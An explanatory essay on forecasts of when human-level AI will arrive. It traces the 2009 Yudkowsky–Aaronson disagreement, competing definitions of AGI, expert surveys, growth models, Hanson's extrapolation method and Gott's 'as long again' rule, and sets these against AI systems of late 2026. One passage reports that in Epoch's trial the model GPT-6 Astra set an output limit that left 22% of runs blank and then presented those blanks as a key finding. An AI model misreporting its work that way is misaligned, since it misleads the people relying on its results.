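# Will human-level AI arrive this century or take over a thousand years? The forecasts and the role of self-accelerating progress

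## The 2009 disagreement and the terms it uses

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can. Forecasts of when people will build one range from a few years to several thousand. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how hard the problem is and how much AI will speed up its own development. Forecasters also define human-level AI differently, so those who seem to disagree about a date are often predicting different machines.

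In August 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson gave forecasts that span nearly the whole range, in a discussion recorded for bloggingheads.tv, a website of filmed dialogues. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Aaronson was an assistant professor at MIT who worked on quantum computing. In the transcript, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, Yudkowsky begins by saying that in the "not-too-distant future" people will build an AI smart enough to improve itself, and that it will keep doing so until it is a superintelligence by human standards. Aaronson objected to "not-too-distant" and asked whether it meant decades. Yudkowsky settled on "one to ten decades", "probably on the lower side of that". Aaronson's own estimate was "a few thousand years".

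Counted from 2009, Yudkowsky's range runs from 2019 to 2109, with the earlier dates favored. Aaronson gave a number because Yudkowsky had asked for one, and he meant it loosely and half-jokingly. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent": if the wait is 10^k years, he did not know whether k was 3 or 4, and he allowed that the wait might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. His low end is therefore roughly Yudkowsky's high end, but the middles of the two ranges differ by well over a factor of ten.

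The two men spent much of the conversation arguing about how to interpret quantum mechanics, but neither thought that the laws of physics rule out superhuman AI. Aaronson said that computers smarter than people could build still smarter ones, up to whatever limit nature sets, without violating physical law as he understands it, and that he saw no objection in principle. He called his difference with Yudkowsky quantitative, but added that a large enough quantitative difference can look like a qualitative one. The difference does change what a person ought to do. In the comments under his blog post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson told a reader who thought the whole subject pointless that anyone who believed superhuman AI was near, and that present actions had some chance of shaping it, would be sensible to become obsessed with it.

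Yudkowsky and Aaronson never quite settled which event they were forecasting. Yudkowsky started from a machine that improves itself into a superintelligence, and later asked how a civilization with moon-sized computers could still lack "human level intelligence". Aaronson spoke of "human-level AI" at one point and at another described his few thousand years as the time to superintelligence. The distinction matters little for Yudkowsky's forecast, since he expected a self-improving machine to pass quickly from the human level to far above it. For anyone who expects slow progress beyond the human level, the two events could be decades or centuries apart. The two headline figures are therefore not, strictly speaking, estimates for the same event, but they are so far apart that the two men disagree under either definition.

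### Milestones and their wording

The most common name for the milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is also the least stable. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, dates the name to 2001 and 2002, when a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed it, and Yudkowsky took part in the discussion. A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. The word "general" distinguished this goal from programs that play chess or filter spam.

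Since then, the meaning of AGI has drifted. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness. Musser treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

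Human-level AI has a person's breadth and competence in intellectual work. Superintelligence has the same breadth but is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Automating all jobs is different because it also depends on physical ability and cost. A machine might match any lawyer or mathematician and still be unable to wire a house, or it might do the work only at a price that no employer would pay.

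Many of the dates quoted in this debate come from surveys, so the exact wording matters. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers periodically since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept that wording for the 2023 round. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI is a stricter standard than its name suggests, because machines that only matched human workers, or outperformed them at a higher cost, would not meet it.

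Grace and colleagues defined "full automation of labor" in terms of occupations. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor arrives when this is true of every occupation. The machines only have to be feasible to build, so the milestone could arrive before anyone loses a job. Respondents put the two milestones about 70 years apart, at 2047 and 2116, although one might expect them to fall close together because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

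The change of wording barely alters the event, but it moved the answer by about a lifetime. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. Respondents considered particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) before the question about all occupations, and this may have shifted their expectations. Some may have pictured only manual work when they read the word "occupations", and some may have forecast adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instruction.

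Other researchers use the initials HLMI for something easier to achieve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a survey from 2019, uses them for "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach it when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks are those in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. No single machine needs to be general, because different machines can do different tasks. Descriptions of the same survey can also differ on what HLMI covers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the HLMI of a 2025 forecasting survey as covering every task, "seemingly including robotics". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering every cognitive task, which excludes robotics. Both give 2030 as the median date.

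The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, uses a more careful definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against the standard of 2025, and may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor. This definition doesn't require robots, but it does require a single product to reach a high level of skill in all these occupations. A footnote to the article instead requires the system to beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". In a field such as mathematics,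 the top performers are far above the 90th percentile.

According to Wu Jiangfeng's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" could mean 51% of that work.

### The definitions against the systems of late 2026

These differences began to matter in practice on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), observed that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

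The case for Brockman is strongest in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI also announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof. This is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had estimated that AI was 27 years away from solving a problem of this kind.

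How much this proof counts depends on the wording of the definitions. The definition of HLMI uses the plural "machines", so the internal model's work counts toward it. LEAP requires a commercially available system, so the same work doesn't count until OpenAI sells that model. As the AGI Society points out, the proof also doesn't show that Astra is AGI, because a different system found it.

Astra is much weaker elsewhere. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Wu describes as closer to real office procedures, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the aim of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organization behind that test, said it did not claim Astra was AGI.

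Epoch AI ran a more direct trial by giving leading models the work that its own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results by the standards for a human employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models often failed because of poor judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 did make basic charts well enough, most of the time, that Epoch dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the successors of both models did not meet the employee standard either.

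Epoch is one small employer with its own standards for good work, and its tasks don't represent the whole economy. But a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a definition beginning with "every" is not met, and research at Epoch is a primarily non-physical occupation, so it can settle the strict definitions. The looser ones depend on shares of all work that nobody has measured.

| Definition | What it demands | Systems of late 2026 |
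|---|---|---|
| Generality alone, as Agüera y Arcas uses it in Musser | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Met, and by his account years ago |
| OpenAI's charter, in Wu | High autonomy; better than people at most economically valuable work | Unclear: nobody has counted the share, and the need for human correction tells against autonomy |
| Human-level machine intelligence, in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the 2019 median worker | Almost certainly not met, since the list includes manual work; unclear for desk work alone |
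| AGI, in LEAP's main wording | 90th-percentile skill in every non-physical occupation | Not met |
| High-level machine intelligence, in Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | Not met |
| Full automation of labor, in Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Not met |

Human-level AI in the plain sense, roughly every intellectual task a person can do, is also not here. Planning a sound experiment and designing a readable graphic are ordinary intellectual tasks, and the best models still do them badly. The word "roughly" leaves room for argument, which will get harder to settle as the exceptions become fewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". This unevenness appears even between neighboring technical fields. Lee,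 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on the index for software.

These definitions also don't specify how reliable the AI must be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Two forecasters using these different standards could watch the same model and disagree about how near the milestone is.

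### Medians, distributions and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually report it as a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two forecasters may both give 2045, though one is nearly sure of the 2040s and the other thinks any year from 2028 to 2150 is plausible.

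The LEAP figures show how much a single date can hide. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", but the remaining 20% belongs in the sum. Multiplied through, the chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (The multiplication is rough, because each figure is a median of many people's answers.)

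By this standard, neither man gave a full timeline in 2009. Yudkowsky gave a range without saying how sure he was of it, and Aaronson gave only an order of magnitude.

Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress once AI does most AI research. Yudkowsky distinguished it from timing during the conversation. He said he had disagreed with the economist Robin Hanson less about when AI would come than about whether a sharp upward rush, which Yudkowsky calls "FOOM", or continued exponential growth at a faster rate would follow. Any view on timing can be combined with any view on takeoff. A person might expect human-level AI in 2035 and slow progress afterwards, or expect no such AI for three centuries and then an upheaval within a year. Aaronson expected plenty of warning, with AI reaching the level of an ant and then a frog along the way.

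The two questions are separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. AI might take over most AI research while it is still poor at other things. Takeoff would then begin before human-level AI exists and make it arrive sooner. METR (2025), an organization that measures how well AI systems work on their own, notes that in some economic models the automation of AI research compresses many years of progress into months. If that happened before human-level AI arrived, a forecast that assumed the old pace would predict a date far too late.

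### Three kinds of growth

How late human-level AI arrives depends on the shape of the growth in AI progress. Suppose some measure of that progress starts at 1 and takes eight years to reach 2.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so a quantity measured every eight years could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the quantity could be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next ones might take four years, two years, one year and then half a year. The table shows how many years each kind of growth takes to reach a given level.

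| Level | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 56 | 24 | 14 |
| 16 | 120 | 32 | 15 |
| 32 | 248 | 40 | 15.5 |

An observer who measured only at the start and at year eight could not tell the three curves apart. Yet if human-level AI were at level 32, it would take about 250 years to arrive on the first curve, 40 years on the second and less than 16 on the third. If the superexponential series continued without end, it would pass every finite level before year 16. No real process does that, so anyone who forecasts with such a curve should explain where it stops. Yudkowsky and Hanson were more or less disagreeing over the last two columns, though Hanson's exponential would start to double faster once AI arrived.

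A doubling time could shrink through feedback, or bootstrapping, in which progress in AI speeds up further progress in AI. The strong form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, uses that term for AI that helps his scientists design, train and debug new models, and that he calls it a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

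## The case for centuries or millennia

Aaronson explained his long estimate a year before the conversation, in the blog post *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would be able to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson doubted this would happen even by 2300. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

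He qualified the estimate by saying that black swans (rare surprises that nobody can plan for) might come along. He had cut this caveat from his first draft because he thought it might confuse people, but he restored it after a reader objected to the estimate. In the comments he explained that his estimate of centuries or millennia depends on there being no surprise big enough to change the terms of the question, and that this assumption is far from safe.

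Aaronson gave his reasons partly in the post, partly in the comments below it and partly in the 2009 conversation. Put together as an argument, they come to this:

1. Researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would have to answer before they could build a human-level AI.
2. Building one means matching the results of about a billion years of evolution.
3. AI researchers have badly underestimated such problems before, most famously computer vision.
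4. Technology in general is advancing more slowly than it used to.
5. A field can make real progress for a very long time without coming near its final goal.

Therefore human-level AI is probably many centuries or millennia away.

None of these premises includes a length of time, and all five could be true of a problem that takes 50 years. They are better reasons to think AI is hard than to think it will take thousands of years. In a conversation with Aaronson, Yudkowsky suggested that intelligence felt very hard to Aaronson, who then chose a number of years that sounded equally impressive. Aaronson said this was basically correct.

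### Difficulty and distance

Aaronson called the unanswered questions his most important reason. In his own field, theoretical computer science, people can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. The best-known example is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson didn't work on it, because researchers were still stuck on vastly easier questions, and he thought about human-level AI the same way. He added in *The Singularity Is Far* that mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even their greatest predecessors could say almost nothing useful about how far away the proofs were.

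That is as good a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI is far off as anyone who is sure that it is near. Aaronson partly accepted the point about those who think it is far off. When a reader remarked that the main difficulty was judging how hard the problem is, he agreed that AI is "a problem so hard that we don't even know how hard it is".

Yudkowsky argued in the comments that nobody understands intelligence well enough to rule out a shortcut to AI, whereas astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen and can be confident that nobody will find a shortcut. People who don't know how to build an AI will feel that the task is very hard, he argued, and will mistake that feeling for knowledge that the solution is a long way off. He cited heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy, which he said looked fifty years away or impossible when they were a century off and still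 looked that way when they were five years off.

Aaronson disputed the history, replying that physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that building an atomic bomb would require turning a whole country into a factory for enriching uranium, as Niels Bohr put it. Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, answered that most physicists, including Einstein and Fermi, still thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible as late as 1939. Both accounts can be roughly right, because chemists discovered fission only at the end of 1938. Before that, nobody had a basis for predicting when a bomb would be built, but soon afterwards a good physicist could estimate the resources it would require. If AI is similar, nobody will be able to forecast it well until the decisive idea is known.

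Aaronson didn't expect a decisive idea to produce human-level AI, and much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes down to this. Yudkowsky had written of "AI's key", while Aaronson saw a problem more like cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. In 2009 he told Yudkowsky that if nine people in a basement could produce a superintelligence with some mathematics, he had no intuition that it couldn't happen within 20 years. But he didn't expect it to happen that way, since most technology comes from a large worldwide effort.

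### Evolution and the summer project

Aaronson judged the size of the task partly by how long evolution took over it. But elapsed time is a poor measure of the work that engineers have to do. Evolution has no plans, and birds took far longer to evolve than people took to build airplanes. (Forecasters also restate the comparison as an amount of computing, which is easier to argue with.)

William Newman, another commenter on *The Singularity Is Far*, looked instead at what evolution had produced. Judging by the rough number of genes that control the layout of a baby's brain, he thought that a machine able to learn about as well as a baby might need a design no more complicated than the Unix operating system or Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Those systems took several elegant ideas and a lot of tinkering, so Newman accepted that AI would need more than one key idea. Even so, people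 had such systems working about ten years after affordable hardware existed. He expected designs to generally lag their hardware by a decade at most, though he allowed exceptions such as the stability of planetary orbits, which took mathematicians centuries to analyze. Since he expected the hardware for AI within the next ten years, that put AI at about 2028 or earlier. The weakness in his argument is that a short design can still be hard to find, just as a ten-digit password can be hard to guess.

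Computer vision gives Aaronson better support. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers thought that making a computer see was about as hard as a student's summer project. Oliver Faugeras, a vision researcher quoted by another commenter, wrote that forty years later the task was still unsolved and seemed formidable. He attributed this partly to naive introspection, which had led researchers to overlook how complex perception is.

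If a task is forecast to take a summer and takes forty years, the forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 160. If a forecast of thirty years were wrong by the same factor, the true figure would be 4,800 years, close to Aaronson's few thousand. Neither Aaronson nor Yudkowsky made this calculation, and one notorious mistake is a weak basis for it, but it suggests how a sensible person could arrive at so large a number. Researchers made that mistake because they underestimated something that people do without effort. It doesn't follow that they would underestimate tasks that people find hard, such as proving theorems.

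### Slow progress

Aaronson also thought that technology in general was slowing down. In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that the average American's life had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, and that transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" in half a century. He thought computing was slowing too, because single processor cores had more or less stopped getting faster. Further gains would have to come from running many cores in parallel, and for many problems each added core helps less than the last.

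Vassar disagreed about the past, pointing out that life expectancy for Westerners who had already reached 10 or 20 had risen much faster in the later half-century, and that the pace of change had increased worldwide. He did accept part of the forecast. Because investment in science had grown exponentially while progress had stayed about constant, he thought progress might slow sharply in 30 or 40 years, when there are no new populations left to bring into research. Little of this bears on AI in particular, since software can improve for decades even if airliners fly no faster. Of Aaronson's examples, processors matter most for AI, but that example has held up poorly because neural networks, the basis of today's AI, run very well in parallel.

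The two men nearly agreed on the last premise. Aaronson wrote that nothing in the history of science supports the idea that a field must be either failing or on course to finish within our lifetimes. Vassar accepted that the work could take centuries but doubted that it would take millennia. He could think of a few goals reached through centuries of steady progress, but essentially none reached through millennia of it. Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt in 2009. He argued that a few thousand years would mean that four to six times the distance covered since Galileo still lies ahead, and that nobody knows what a thousand years of science can do because science has not existed that long.

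Vassar's observation is weaker than it looks because modern science is only about four centuries old. A goal that needed two thousand years of it would still be unfinished, so it couldn't be on his list. But Aaronson has no completed example of such a goal either. Vassar also noticed a tension within Aaronson's post, which had argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. If so, it is odd to predict that people will pursue one fixed goal for several thousand years.

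Aaronson also gave some weight to the Doomsday argument, which holds that a person should not expect to be among the very first of all the people who will ever live. If most civilizations grow fast and then destroy themselves, most people live shortly before the end. He treated this only as a check on optimism. It is a reason to doubt that humanity will last long enough to build human-level AI, but it does not affect how hard that AI is to build.

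### Dividing by the share already covered

Robin Hanson calculated his long estimate. In *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), he replied to Aaronson and agreed that AI written by hand looked very hard and far off. He expected brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer) to come sooner, probably within half a century or so.

Starting in 2012, Hanson asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human ability their subfields had covered in the past 20 years. His own answer, for the areas he knew best, was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from such estimates by dividing 20 years by the share covered to get the total time, then subtracting the 20 years already passed. This leaves 200 − 20 = 180 years at 10% and 400 − 20 = 380 years at 5%.

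The answers varied enormously. The table applies the same division to some of those in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Researcher, year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | 1% | 1,980 |
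| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Kautz and Boi Faltings said that computers had already surpassed people in one subfield, constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in a timetable). The median of all the answers is 372 years from 2020, or 2392. Hanson said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) that he expected computers as capable as the brain in two to four centuries, or within about a century if people manage to emulate brains.

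The division assumes that progress is linear, with every twenty years covering the same distance. Suppose again that some measure of progress starts at 1, doubles in the first eight years and has to reach 32. It has then covered 1 part in 31 of the distance, so Hanson's method gives 248 years in total. If the growth is exponential, the true figure is 40. Researchers may have allowed for this when they judged the distance, but they weren't asked to. Of the nine answers that included a view on the pace, four described progress as speeding up, three as steady and two as slowing. Researchers' computers had also improved enormously in those twenty years, so projecting the same pace over centuries assumes centuries of similar improvement.

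AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, and their answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Experience explains part of the gap, because Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight respondents with that much experience implied 142 years, while those of the 69 with less than ten years implied 24. The experienced researchers were averaging over slow decades that the newer ones never saw, and two-thirds of all respondents said that progress was accelerating. Which group to believe depends on whether the faster recent pace lasts, and so far it has.

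The method also dates human-level AI to when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts warned that reaching human level in a few subfields might be enough, or that an important subfield might not exist yet. Large language models are not among the subfields in Hanson's survey, and they now do work that the survey divides among several subfields.

### McCarthy and Brooks

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) that human-level AI still required major conceptual advances and was "probably far off". McCarthy (2004) gave a range, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." That range fits Aaronson's argument about unanswered questions better than Aaronson's own number did, because a person who doesn't know what is missing can't rule out finding it soon. McCarthy was more certain that neither computers a thousand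 times faster nor bigger neural networks would be enough. Today's language models did need a new design, published in 2017, but faster computers and bigger networks have achieved far more than he allowed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave one of the longest forecasts in an IEEE Spectrum feature, where Kurzweil predicted 2029. Brooks reworded the question to ask about machines recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered that they were well over 100 years away, "maybe many hundred". Including consciousness makes his target harder to reach than human-level AI, and much harder to check.

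In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people misdate technologies because they confuse stages that take very different lengths of time. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes far more, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Mass adoption typically takes another twenty or more, even for software, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. His example of a slow idea is neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts published a model of a neuron in 1943, the kind of artificial neuron still used today was established by 1960, neural networks became the dominant method for labeling images in 2012, and language models followed a decade later.

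The example shows how slowly an idea can mature, but also that this family of ideas is past the slow stage. Brooks himself writes that once a technique works in the laboratory, major improvements often arrive about every six months. The remaining long stages, adoption and economic change, come after the machine exists. His reasoning supports a distant date for human-level AI only if neural networks need another idea that is decades away.

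Brooks has had some success with this approach. In 2018 he predicted that AI's next big thing would not be generally accepted before 2023, and that its key paper had already been published. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this as correct, but admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

Toby Walsh asked 300 AI experts when computers would match all human cognitive abilities. In his talk *2062*, named after their median answer, he said that very few of them answered more than 100 years.

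### Very far, intractable or never

None of these forecasters thought human-level AI impossible. McCarthy said most directly that people can make computers do anything that people can do. Aaronson mentioned two thinkers who disagree, John Searle and Roger Penrose. Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He was objecting to calling the machine a mind, and a machine could do every intellectual task without understanding anything in his sense. Penrose claimed that human thought includes steps no computer can carry out, which would rule out human-level AI.

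More recent objections also question whether human-level AI is achievable. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the human mind and brain form a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to reproduce in software. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning humanlike behavior from data is intractable, meaning that the computing required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could do it. However, their proof concerns a general learning problem, and human behavior may have regularities that make it easier to learn.

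People who expect human-level AI to take a thousand years should shorten their forecast when machines gain abilities ahead of schedule, whereas those who believe it is out of reach can treat each new ability as a narrower success and keep their view.

### The premises after 2025 and 2026

In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson said that proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a second or less would be a clear sign of greater-than-human intelligence. Newman thought this bar was much higher than necessary. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026, two months after OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

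Proofs like these badly weaken the argument from unanswered questions, because researchers built the systems that produced them without first working out what intelligence is or how it works. McCarthy had already noted in 2004 that a learning system might reach human-level performance without the understanding he hoped to gain from logic. Aaronson's remark that nobody can judge the distance to the top has held up better. The best models can prove such theorems and still fail Epoch AI's trial of ordinary office research, so success at one kind of task is a poor guide to what remains.

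AI has not slowed down, whatever has happened to transport and energy. A field can advance for generations without nearing its goal, but this is much harder to believe of AI now that its systems do a large share of intellectual tasks. Aaronson's estimate of centuries or millennia also assumed no black swans. The success of very large neural networks plausibly counts as one, in which case the estimate does not apply. He has since withdrawn it.

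The argument from evolution holds up best for moving around and handling things, which animals did long before anyone did mathematics. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, knows of no solid demonstration of a robot that can help an old person wash, use the toilet or get out of bed. No laboratory has shown one that can navigate almost any US home, either. He writes that the homes in humanoid robot demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. One of his own companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. He still expects no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

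Those dates are lower limits, so they are compatible with a wait of 30 years or 300. They also apply more to HLMI and the full automation of labor than to human-level AI, which doesn't need to do physical work.

Even for robotic hands, a forecast of millennia looks hard to defend. Aaron Dollar told Hanson in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take at least 1,980 more years. Brooks expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036, but his 2018 list, with the note "I hope!", has dexterous robot hands generally available by 2040.

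## Turning ignorance into a probability distribution

A forecaster who is unconvinced by arguments that human-level AI is easy or hard to build may claim to know almost nothing about when it will arrive. That claim still implies something about the date, and in 2009 Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagreed about what. Aaronson had said that his uncertainty was in the exponent, so his prior (the probabilities he would assign before looking at particular evidence) "just becomes logarithmic". A logarithmic prior gives each tenfold range the same probability, so a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 years or 100 to 1,000 years.

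Yudkowsky answered that anyone who literally used such a prior should expect AI to take about as long again as it already had. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so in 2009 that meant another 50 or 60 years. He added that if AI did take 50 more years, a forecaster using this prior would still think it was 100 years away two days before it arrived. Aaronson replied that he was not talking about a uniform prior over all exponents, which doesn't exist. Yudkowsky said it was an improper prior, and Aaronson agreed.

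An improper prior is a way of weighting possibilities in which the weights add up to infinity. There are infinitely many tenfold ranges, so if each has the same probability, the total is zero when that probability is zero and eventually passes 100% when it is any larger. No genuine probability distribution can therefore treat all the ranges alike. Statisticians use improper priors anyway, because evidence can turn one into a proper distribution. The fact that AI had not arrived by 2009 is not enough to do this, since it rules out the shorter waits but leaves infinitely many longer ranges, so Yudkowsky's "as long again" needs one more step.

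### As long again

The physicist J. Richard Gott supplied that step in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He argued that people with no reason to think they are observing something at a special time should treat the present as a random moment in its life. The search for human-level AI has a life in this sense, which ends when somebody succeeds. Suppose the search has lasted *a* years so far. If the present is a random moment, the share of the search that is already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The search will last more than *r* further years only if that share is below *a*/(*a* + *r*), so

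chance of waiting more than *r* further years = *a*/(*a* + *r*).

When *r* equals *a*, the chance is one half, which is Yudkowsky's "as long again". The rule is scale-invariant, so it gives the same answer whether one counts in months or centuries. Gott first tried this reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old, and predicted it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) connects the rule to the observation that the longer books, buildings and some other things have lasted, the longer they tend to keep lasting.

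Gott also derived the rule from the logarithmic prior, which weights each possible total duration *T* by 1/*T*. He multiplied this by another 1/*T*, because a longer search contains more moments at which someone might observe it, so observing it at exactly its present age, *a*, is less likely. The resulting weights, 1/*T*², do add up to a finite total for all durations longer than *a*, and the formula follows.

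In 2009, *a* was 53. The year 2100 was 91 years away, so the chance of waiting longer than that was 53/144, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of human-level AI by 2100. The chance of waiting more than 1,000 years was 53/1,053, or 5%, and the chance of waiting more than 5,000 years, the figure Yudkowsky took Aaronson to mean, was about 1%. Yudkowsky's own range of one to ten decades has a probability of almost 50%, with 16% for an earlier arrival and 35% for a later one.

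In 2026, *a* is 70, and the chance of human-level AI by 2100 has fallen to 51%. The chance of waiting another 1,000 years has risen to 6.5%, and the even-odds date has moved from 2062 to 2096. In those 17 years, AI went from struggling to label photographs to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the formula treats them only as 17 more years of failure. Each year without human-level AI moves the even-odds date two years later, regardless of progress. The rule is meant for someone who knows only how long the search has lasted, and anyone who follows AI in 2026 knows more than that.

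Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, thinks Gott's derivations fail even on their own terms. Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that half the people at a baseball game are trivially in the first half of their lives, but that this doesn't give a 60-year-old in the crowd an even chance of reaching 120. Once the age is known, he argues, one should rule out the durations that are too short and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged, without multiplying by Gott's second factor of 1/*T*.

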